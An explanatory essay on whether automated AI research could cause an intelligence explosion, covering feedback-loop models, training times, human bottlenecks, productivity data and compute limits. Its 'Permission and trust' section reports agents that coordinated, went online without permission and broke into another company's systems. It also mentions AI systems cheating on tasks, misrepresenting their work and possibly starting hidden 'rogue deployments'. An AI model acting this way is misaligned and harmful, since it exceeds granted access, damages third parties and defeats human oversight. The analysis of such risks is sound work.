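Training data differs from fuel in two ways. First, training on text doesn't use it up, so every company can use the same pages, and models keep what they have learned. A company that runs out of new text can no longer expand that input, but it doesn't fall back as an economy would if it ran out of fuel. Second, heat from coal can do most of what heat from wood can do, but a model may learn very little about treating patients from a million correct proofs.

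### Narrow and broad acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop through software requires only the narrow ones. AI research is well suited to training on tasks with checkable results, because AI systems can make a change, run it and measure the result. So a lack of good medical or business data might not slow AI research much, even if it held back progress in medicine and management.

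Their model gives a condition for broad capabilities to accelerate as well. Suppose the growth exponent p for efficiency is 1.3, so each doubling of efficiency raises its growth rate by 23 percent. Suppose also that each doubling makes further efficiency gains 25 percent less useful for medicine, because the models have already learned most of what they can from the medical data. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate of medical ability by 1.23 × 0.75, or about 0.92, so medical progress slows by about 8 percent per doubling while AI research keeps accelerating. If efficiency gains became only 10 percent less useful with each doubling, medical progress would accelerate too.

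Many of the most striking results of 2026 were in fields where a computer can check much of the work. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid, a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. AI also found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. The medical example on the list is a system that proposes new uses for existing drugs, but researchers still have to test those uses.

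Outside these fields, the measured effects were small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

This contrast fits the idea of a narrow acceleration, but it isn't a clean test. The survey covers years when models were much weaker, and companies take time to adopt new tools. The contrast is also between the best results in some fields and average results across the economy. A fairer test would track how quickly models improve at medical or management tasks that experts grade without knowing whether a person or an AI did the work.

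Progress could also spread from narrow fields to broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system working on narrow research problems might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. Slow and costly feedback would then limit progress much less, because a model could learn more from each experiment or patient.

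## Experiments, training runs and the time each cycle takes

An AI system that learned more from each experiment would need less compute, but it might still have to wait for results. Suppose a laboratory has to run twenty experiments one after another because each depends on the result of the last. If each takes two days on 1,000 chips, the work takes 40 days. Another 1,000 chips would let the laboratory pursue a second idea at the same time, but the first would still take 40 days unless the extra chips made each experiment faster. A better researcher might need only ten experiments and finish in 20 days, but each experiment would still take two days unless someone changed it or the way it runs.

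The supply of compute, the choice of experiments and the time each experiment takes can therefore limit research separately. AI systems have recently become much better at choosing experiments, but there is less evidence about how much they can reduce the time each one takes.

### How well AI chooses experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments when someone else does the coding. They wrote eight AI research tasks and kept them secret, but published an example that they didn't use in the test. In the example, the researcher has to pick 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts unseen text as well as possible.

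The AI under test describes an experiment in words. A separate agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. The AI under test then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard for that task.

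The main measure is how much chip time a model needs to match the experts. If the best expert took 40 hours to reach a result and a model took 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95 percent range 1.15 to 4.37), which is like doing 40 hours of experiments in about 17. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay.

On this measure, the best models have doubled their efficiency every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, measured against the experts' results, has doubled about every 15 months throughout. One likely reason is that scores rise slowly late in an attempt, so a slightly better researcher can reach a given score much sooner. The three-month figure may therefore reflect how quickly AI reaches results that experts could also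 reach, more than how far beyond those results it can go.

Every model used the same coding agent, so differences between models come from their choice of experiments. The test therefore doesn't measure how well Opus 5.5 writes code, or whether it could carry out experiments too difficult for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 performed about as well when it did both jobs itself as when it worked through a separate copy, but that is weak evidence of how a model better than its coding agent would perform. The tasks also specify the problem and use only one chip, so the models didn't have to decide which problems were worth solving or plan hundreds of experiments to run side by side.

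Real research seldom has such a clear measure of success either. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. They also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a major component that was new to the research literature. The human experts produced none either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for that kind of invention.

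AI could also skip experiments whose results it can predict. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments. Random variation limits how accurate any prediction can be. The simplest guess is that an experiment will score the same as the one before it, and models are now about halfway from the accuracy of that guess to the limit. On the current trend, they would be 90 percent of the way there around October 2030.

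Better choices of experiments could still strengthen the feedback loop considerably. The models' efficiency has recently doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point makes experimental compute go about 16 percent further. Jaffe and Sherburn added this effect to Cunningham and colleagues' model. If AI did all the research and the same rate held in the leading laboratories, progress could sustain itself under most of that model's plausible values. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress could sustain itself only under the more favourable values, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending.

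### Infinite growth needs ever shorter cycles

Even if a laboratory chooses its experiments perfectly, it has to train a new model before that model can help build the next one. Ord proves that capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if the lengths of all future cycles add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit over those cycles.

Infinitely many cycles can fit into a finite time only if the cycles shorten fast enough. Suppose the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. A thousand cycles then take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4, but the total grows without limit, so only a finite number fit in before any given date. If the second cycle instead takes a quarter of a year, the third a ninth, and so on, infinitely many fit into about 1.6 years.

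Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the cycles shorten fast enough, however large the gain in each cycle. If they do, adding the same small amount each time is enough. The simple growth equation has no condition on cycle times because it treats feedback as instant.

Ord illustrates the role of cycle time with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose that AI does all the research needed to keep computers improving, and that the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. Computer speed becomes infinite after 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

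Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to build and install new chips. The table shows when each doubling would finish.

| Doublings | Speed (start = 1) | Years, no minimum | Years, three-month minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.88 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
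| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | about 1 million | just under 4 | 7.75 |

The minimum makes no difference until the fifth doubling. At four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast. From then on, growth no longer accelerates, but computers become 16 times as fast every year, compared with 41 percent faster per year during the first doubling.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could follow a similar course, shifting from the slow exponential growth of human research to a much faster exponential, then levelling off near some ceiling. An observer who saw only the accelerating part could easily mistake it for hyperbolic growth.

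Growth becomes exponential only if each cycle multiplies capability by the same factor. If that factor kept rising, the growth rate would keep rising too, though capability would never become infinite. If each cycle added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear.

### Why faster research can't make up for a slow cycle

Burtsev's model also includes a delay, τ, between an improvement in AI and the resulting boost to research. When the reproduction number, R, is above 1, each small improvement leads to a larger one later. Doing research faster speeds this up, but only towards a limit:

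maximum growth rate = ln(R)/τ

With R = 1.5 and a six-month delay, the limit is 0.405/0.5, or about 0.81 a year. This continuous rate means multiplying by 1.5 every six months, or by 2.25 every year. If a discovery put AI 1 percent ahead of where it would otherwise have been, the lead could grow to at most about 2.25 percent after a year. The limit applies only to this lead, and AI capability as a whole may be growing much faster for other reasons.

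According to the equation behind the limit, faster research adds little to growth once the delay dominates. If the lead is growing by 34 percent a year, research ten times as fast would raise that to about 97 percent, and research a hundred times as fast would raise it to about 121 percent, just short of the limit of 125. Halving the delay to three months would raise the limit to about fivefold growth a year.

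Burtsev chose six months as a plausible delay and didn't measure it. The delay covers the whole process of turning an improvement into a better research tool, so it can be longer than a training run.

### How long training takes

Training runs are probably the most important slow step, according to Chan and colleagues, and can take three months or more. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models has grown by about 40 percent a year since 2020. An explosion would need training time to fall instead, but developers chose longer runs to get more computation and could choose shorter ones.

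Developers have a reason not to let training runs get much longer, because a company with a fixed release date can instead start a shorter run later, with better chips and algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated in *The longest training run* that runs longer than 14 to 15 months would achieve less than shorter runs that started later. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, a run of L years achieves an amount of training proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. By Epoch AI's newer figures, algorithms improve threefold a year and chips give 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length is about 8.6 months. If runs keep lengthening at the current rate, they would reach that length around 2027.

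The same formula implies that faster progress would shorten training runs, because the methods used in a long run would be out of date by the time it finished. If algorithms improved ten times as fast as they do now, the best length for a run would fall to about a month. But on the same chips, a one-month run does only about an eighth as much computation as an 8.6-month run.

More chips can also shorten a run of a given size. The original GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, calculates that one Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could already do 23 such runs a month. If a single run could use the whole data centre efficiently, it would take about 31 hours. A single run may not be able to do so, because each training step starts from the result of the last, and extra chips speed up each step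 only to a point.

Research has a similar limit, because some experiments can't begin until others have finished. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the usual models of an intelligence explosion leave this out. These models treat a million researchers working for a day as interchangeable with a thousand working for nearly three years.

### Ways to shorten the wait

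A company can improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch. It can give the model more reinforcement learning or fine-tune it, which means training it briefly on a narrower set of examples. Such training has traditionally taken much less time than pretraining, though companies now do more of it. Chan and colleagues see repeated improvement of one model as a possible way to avoid long training runs, but there is no direct evidence of how much a model could improve this way.

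A company can also improve a model's scaffold, the software around it that manages its tools, memory and instructions. This doesn't change the model, and one round can take only seconds. An AI system could rewrite its own scaffold thousands of times a day, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. The shortest cycles seem to affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, while designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines can take decades.

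More efficient training may be the most lasting way to shorten runs, because a company can use part of each efficiency gain to save time. Forethought gives the example of training that becomes 30 times as efficient. A company could use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to 20 days, and the remaining factor of ten to make the model more capable. If every generation brought a similar gain, runs would keep getting shorter.

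### How much retraining would slow an explosion

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this trade would slow the acceleration. Its central assumption is that AI software must double in efficiency about five times for software research to go twice as fast. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which requires a sixth doubling. The acceleration then takes about 20 percent longer but doesn't stop. The need to retrain matters most in the most explosive scenarios. If one doubling were otherwise enough to double the pace, retraining would raise that to two.

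This assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also simulated a sudden change in which AI takes over all the research when training runs still take 100 days and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months the simulated explosion would last with and without retraining, and what would happen if the first run took 30 days instead.

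| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | 30-day first run | 100-day first run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

With the longer first run, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining. Forethought concludes that the explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless companies shorten their runs beforehand or gain a lot from methods that don't require a new model.

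The simulation may underestimate the delay from retraining, because its simulated company never trains a model from scratch. The company spends half of its compute on continuously training its existing model, and new methods start to help at once. A design that required a new model would cause a longer delay. The simulation also ends when capability reaches infinity, which Ord's theorem rules out if training can't become arbitrarily short. The durations are best read as rough estimates of how long progress would accelerate before meeting some other limit.

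Neither estimate supports the idea that training time alone would prevent an explosion, but both depend on efficiency gains continuing. If software gains became scarce, a company would have to choose between better models and faster training, and both would improve more slowly.

### Human generations and AI generations

The loop between population and technology had a long cycle too. People took decades to grow up, have children and pass on what they knew, and better technology did little to speed this up. The loop accelerated because the population grew by a larger percentage per generation. If generations are 28 years apart, Kremer's average growth rate for the years 1 to 1600 works out to about 2 percent per generation, and the peak rate of the 1960s to nearly 80 percent. Biology limits how short generations can be and how many children people can have, so population growth had a ceiling,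 but people chose smaller families long before they reached it.

For most of that history, the length of a generation hardly affected the pattern of growth. When each generation adds only 2 percent, a smooth curve describes growth well. It describes AI less well, because AI efficiency has recently been growing about threefold a year and one generation of models can be far better than the last. The time between generations could therefore affect AI's growth early in an explosion, well before AI reached any limit on intelligence.

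But AI has much more room to speed up than people had. About 112 three-month cycles would fit into one human generation, and developers may be able to shorten the cycles further. The table shows the factor by which capability would grow in a year for different cycle times and gains per cycle.

| Gain per cycle | Six-month cycle | Three-month cycle | One-month cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
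| 50 percent | 2.3 | 5.1 | 130 |
| Twofold | 4 | 16 | 4,096 |
| Tenfold | 100 | 10,000 | 1 trillion |

The minimum cycle time limits the growth rate for a given gain per cycle, but each cycle still improves on the last. If efficiency doubled every three months, a year would bring about two and a half years of progress at today's rate, which is a threefold gain a year. If efficiency rose tenfold every three months, a year would bring more than eight years' worth.

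During a three-month training run, AI researchers could prepare many improvements for the next model. Adding more researchers might therefore increase the gain from each cycle, even if it couldn't shorten the cycle. The gain would also depend on how scarce compute was and how much harder the problems had become. The researchers might not learn which improvements work at full scale until the run ended, and a mistake could waste a whole cycle.

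A minimum cycle time does little to prevent rapid change if it is short. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't work these out from how quickly capabilities double, because faster doubling could come from either shorter cycles or larger gains per cycle.

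## Work AI cannot yet do, and the limits of research organisations

Training runs would take time even if AI did all the research. As long as people do part of it, progress also has to wait for them, and people don't get faster every year the way chips and software do.

Suppose a project takes 100 days. Researchers spend 90 of them writing code, running experiments and analysing data, and ten deciding what to try and which results to believe. If AI makes the 90 days of work instant, the project still takes ten days, so research goes only ten times as fast. If AI does that work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, so research goes only about five times as fast.

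A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, but any further gain would have to come from the last ten days, because making AI better at the other 90 would not speed up research any more. If AI took over half of those ten days, the speed-up would be twentyfold.

### Weak links

Economists call tasks weak links when a shortage of any one of them holds back the whole. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of matrix inversion: computers do it extremely quickly, but people still choose which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of total costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

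[1/(1−s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of American output, so at σ = 0.5, infinite productivity in software would raise output by only about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti put mental work at a third of output. Infinite productivity there would add 18 percent at σ = 0.3 and 50 percent at σ = 0.5. The table uses the same formula to show how many times faster research would go.

| Share of research done instantly | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
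| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million |

At σ = 0.5, the formula also gives a tenfold gain when AI does 90 percent of the work. But the 100-day calculation assumes that researchers move to the remaining work once AI has taken over the rest, while the formula assumes that everyone stays in their old role. If nine out of ten employees write code and only the tenth can choose good experiments, instant coding may hardly speed up research. A company can hire and retrain people, so the tenfold figure is probably more accurate over a couple of years than over a couple of months.

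Jones and Tonetti also simulated an economy in which automation leads to more ideas and more ideas lead to more automation. When machines improved relative to people as fast as they have in American business generally (3.6 percent a year), economic growth rose from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. When machines improved as fast as they have in the computer industry (9.5 percent a year), growth approached 10 percent by 2040, and income became infinite shortly before 2060. If people always had to do 3 percent of tasks, growth in both cases eventually fell to 0.5 percent, the rate at which they assume people improve. In the slower simulation, the paths with and without permanent human tasks look the same for about 75 years, so growth rates during that time would not show which path the economy is on.

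These results are better evidence about the whole economy than about AI companies. Even 9.5 percent a year is much slower than the growth in AI's algorithmic efficiency, which has been roughly tripling each year. The historical record of automation is also shaky, because Jones and Tonetti asked a ChatGPT research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

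### Can automation outrun the weak links?

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years, partly because research sectors help one another and higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

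The 100-day project gives a rough idea of how fast that is. Suppose efficiency triples every year, r is 1, the number of staff stays the same and AI does its share of the work instantly. By Jones's research equation, progress then speeds up only if research effort more than triples each year, so the share of work left to people has to shrink more than threefold a year. If people do 30 percent of the work now, they would have to do less than 10 percent in a year and less than 3.3 percent a year after that. As progress speeds up, the human share has to shrink even faster. By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, American business took 73 years to cut the share of tasks that people do from 67 to 19 percent, a 3.5-fold reduction.

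If AI takes over the last task that people do, human work no longer limits research, and what happens next depends on r and the supply of compute. The acceleration must end if people always have to do even one essential task, though research may become a hundred times as fast before then.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *When AI builds itself* gives those on code and staff productivity, and Chan and colleagues report a later figure on autonomous work. The last row of the table is METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

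| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-written code | over 80%, May 2026 | Lines added to the main codebase that Anthropic can trace to Claude |
| Code per engineer | 8-fold, 2024 to spring 2026 | Lines added per day |
| Autonomous work | 26%, August 2026 | Research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision |
| Staff estimate of own output | 4-fold, March 2026 | Median answer from 130 research staff, compared with having no AI |
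| Pace of model improvement | 1.9-fold, autumn 2026 | Growth in capability scores since October 2025, compared with the previous 19 months |

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in October 2025 that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

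The share of work done autonomously is a closer measure of what the weak-link argument is about. It rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent five months later, so the share that still needed closer human involvement fell from 99 to 74 percent. At that rate, the remaining share would halve in a year. That is too slow for acceleration if r is 1, but fast enough if r is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range. Two data points are too few to establish a trend, and high-level supervision also takes people's time.

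METR's estimate is the most relevant to the feedback loop because it measures results. Its 95 percent range is 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up, in which case AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

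### Why self-reports mislead

Staff who say they produce four times as much with AI haven't seen what they would have produced in the same months without it. In a 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR had 16 programmers complete 246 real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the programmers' mistake is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

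AI also changes which work people do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of software error at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic describes this as work nobody would otherwise have done, so counting it as four years of progress would greatly exaggerate the gain. In an earlier Anthropic survey, 27 percent of the work staff did with Claude was of this kind. The March 2026 poll was meant to avoid this problem by covering only projects that people would have worked on anyway. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat below fourfold.

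Finally, when people produce more, overall progress doesn't speed up by the same factor. Anthropic estimated that staff would need roughly ten times the gain it had observed, or about a fortyfold gain, before overall progress doubled. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research is very sceptical and guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough. The arithmetic of the 100-day project shows how a small disagreement about the share of time taken up by people's work can produce a gap this large. If that share is 62.5 percent, making people's work five times as fast doubles the overall pace. If it is 51.3 percent, they have to work about 40 times as fast, and if it is less than half, no gain is enough.

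Later evidence favours Redwood Research's guess. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described the gain from AI in its research as significant but less than twofold. In a private version that METR read, the company's central estimate was just below twofold, and it considered a higher figure plausible.

### What models still do badly

The work AI does worst is mostly the work that would fill the last ten days. According to Anthropic, Claude is still much worse than people at judging which goals to pursue, in engineering as well as research. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They note that a model with high benchmark scores may add little to productivity in real work.

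Anthropic's tests of judgement gave mixed results. The company took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. AI might therefore help most as a second opinion, if researchers could tell when they were going wrong.

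Models do much better once a person has defined the problem. In another Anthropic project, AI agents tried to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

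Many researchers expect people to lose the remaining work gradually. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at leading AI companies, four who used to, and nine academics. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up researchers who still have to oversee it, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs whole projects. One professor predicted that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would then try to remove people from the process. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than company researchers were.

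The sample is small and probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers they found through papers and workshops on related subjects and through personal contacts. The interviews are more useful for showing how researchers think automation would happen than how likely it is. Anthropic's figures for August 2026 suggest that the second stage had begun there within a year of the interviews.

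### Reviewing, choosing and combining work

A company also has to check what its AI systems produce, choose among their ideas and fit the results together. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, so these limits were not yet severe, though some were already visible.

Anthropic says that human review of code has become a new bottleneck. If engineers used to spend a fifth of their time reviewing code and the rest writing it, they can review five times as much once AI does all the writing. A company whose engineers add eight times as much code must still review it faster, review less of it or use AI reviewers. Anthropic found that an AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

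AI speeds up review but also makes it harder. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, AI-written code is generally sloppier, and more often nobody, including the AI systems, fully understands how a piece of code fits into the larger system. Anthropic thinks Claude's code had roughly caught up in quality with its engineers' code by mid-2026. On balance, AI probably eases the shortage of reviewers for code that a computer can test, but worsens it for research conclusions that someone has to think through.

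Setting priorities gets harder when ideas are plentiful. Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, and every one that needs experiments competes for the same chips. AI can help set priorities, since the best models already choose experiments more efficiently than experts do on well-defined tasks. But it may also lead everyone towards the same ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics narrowed by about 5 percent. If AI researchers think alike, they will duplicate more of each other's work, which lowers ψ in Jones's equation. The narrowing isn't inevitable. After AlphaFold2 predicted the structures of proteins, biologists did more basic research on proteins whose structure nobody had known before.

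Combining work can also become a bottleneck, because improvements can affect each other. Ten changes make 45 pairs that might conflict, and 80 make 3,160. Most pairs don't interact, and AI can run the tests that find those that do. Training methods are harder to combine than ordinary code. Gundlach and colleagues found that several improvements in one model can achieve much less than their separate gains imply. Only experiments can reveal such a shortfall, so adding AI researchers would turn some of the coordination problem into a need for more compute.

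### Permission and trust

AI agents need access to code, data and chips to do research, and companies have good reasons to limit that access. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI had about 1,200 agents work separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Chan and colleagues suggest running some automated research on networks with no outside connection. Agents on such a network couldn't fetch a program or dataset themselves, so they would sometimes have to wait for a person to provide it.

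Faster agents don't shorten that wait. Suppose an agent works for two hours and then waits two hours for approval. If the agent becomes ten times as fast, each round takes 2 hours and 12 minutes instead of 4 hours, so the work goes only 1.8 times as fast. Asking for approval half as often would then save far more time than any further increase in the agent's speed.

How often people have to give approval depends on how much they trust the AI. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge. People need to check a worker who may hide mistakes much more closely than one who makes honest mistakes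 and needs only occasional checks.

Better AI could ease this limit by being more reliable or by monitoring other AI systems. It could also make the limit worse, because a more capable agent can do more damage and may be better at hiding it. Models can learn to review code and choose experiments, but becoming more capable isn't enough to earn trust. Permission and trust are therefore the organisational limits that AI progress is least certain to remove.

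Secrecy between companies also slows research, because companies that hide their methods repeat each other's experiments. AI does not change their reasons for secrecy. In Field and colleagues' interviews, half of the 20 researchers with a clear view expected companies to keep models that are good at AI research for internal use.

### Companies and states

The institutions that held back growth in the past often lasted for decades. Russia's government began building railways on a large scale only after it lost a war. An AI company can change its review rules in an afternoon, and it has strong reasons to do so if rivals are moving faster. Organisational limits at one company are therefore unlikely to hold back the field for long, just as guild rules in English towns didn't stop villages from building fulling mills.

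The parallel is weaker for limits that every company shares. If all of them require people to approve important decisions, no company has a faster rival to copy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the research AI could do from the research it actually does, because regulation or slow adoption may keep people in jobs that AI could do as well and as cheaply. Such a limit lasts only as long as the companies or the law keep it in place.

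Even a few human decisions could limit the pace of research if the rest of the work became very fast. If each new model needed 20 approvals, one after another, and each took a day, a company could complete at most 18 generations a year, however fast its AI systems and training runs were. It could shorten the cycle by dropping approvals, but Chan and colleagues warn that people who are less involved in the research may lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice when something has gone wrong.

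## Revenue, chips and political resistance

A company that can complete only 18 generations of models a year can still improve each one by training it on more chips. Customers spend more on better models, and investors put in money because they expect higher sales. This money helps the company buy chips, electricity and data for the next model. This slower loop would work even if AI did no research.

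Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop can run through one company's revenue or through the output of the whole economy. It clearly works within a company already, because a company can grow by winning a larger share of existing spending. Across the economy, it works only if AI raises total output, and there is little sign of that yet. In the survey where nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity so far, respondents expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over the next three years.

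Some of the value AI creates also doesn't go back into improving it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that chatbots are worth much more to users than AI companies earn from them, and the companies can't spend that extra value on chips. But they don't have to wait for revenue, because investors fund most of their spending. The loop can therefore run faster while investors are optimistic, and could reverse if investors lost confidence, even if the models kept improving.

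### How weak loops can accelerate together

In Davidson and colleagues' model, research sectors help one another, so feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone can accelerate together.

Take software and chips, with invented numbers. Software alone has a growth exponent of 0.9 and chips alone have one of 0.8, so progress in either would slow down if the other stood still. But 1 percent better chips speed up software research by 0.2 percent, and 1 percent better software does the same for chip research. Growth accelerates if the product of these two links is larger than the product of the two shortfalls from 1:

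0.2 × 0.2 > (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.8)

The left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.02, so both technologies accelerate. If each link were 0.1, the left side would be 0.01 and both would slow down.

Cunningham and colleagues give a similar condition for feedback loops that involve money. Progress accelerates if the strengths of three channels add up to more than 1. The strengths in this table are again invented.

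| What better AI leads to | Strength |
| --- | --- |
| More efficient software, which makes AI better | 0.6 |
| More output, which buys training compute and data | 0.3 |
| More output, which buys experiments and AI researchers, who make software more efficient | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.1 |

This condition assumes that investment in chips and data rises in proportion to output, without being limited by shortages of power or factories. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the idea in terms of money, with growth becoming explosive when each dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

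Growth can still be slow after passing the threshold. A company can use better software in research almost immediately, but Chan and colleagues note that better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. By Burtsev's formula for the effect of delays, if a small lead can grow at most 2.25-fold a year when each trip round the loop takes six months, it can grow by at most 22 percent a year when each trip takes two years.

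Using qualitative arguments, Forethought estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself once AI has automated research at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, 80,000 Hours expects the slower loops to take 5 to 20 years rather than a few months. The chip loops, which seem most likely to keep accelerating, would therefore also leave the most time to react.

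### Chips, power and factories

The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, though Anthropic is a notable outlier. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about three times its 2025 budget. According to Chan and colleagues, AI companies are now deploying more capital, as a share of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

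Electricity supply is growing far more slowly. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency says delays in grid connections limit growth, as do shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Developers in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia have planned far more data centres than the grid can now support.

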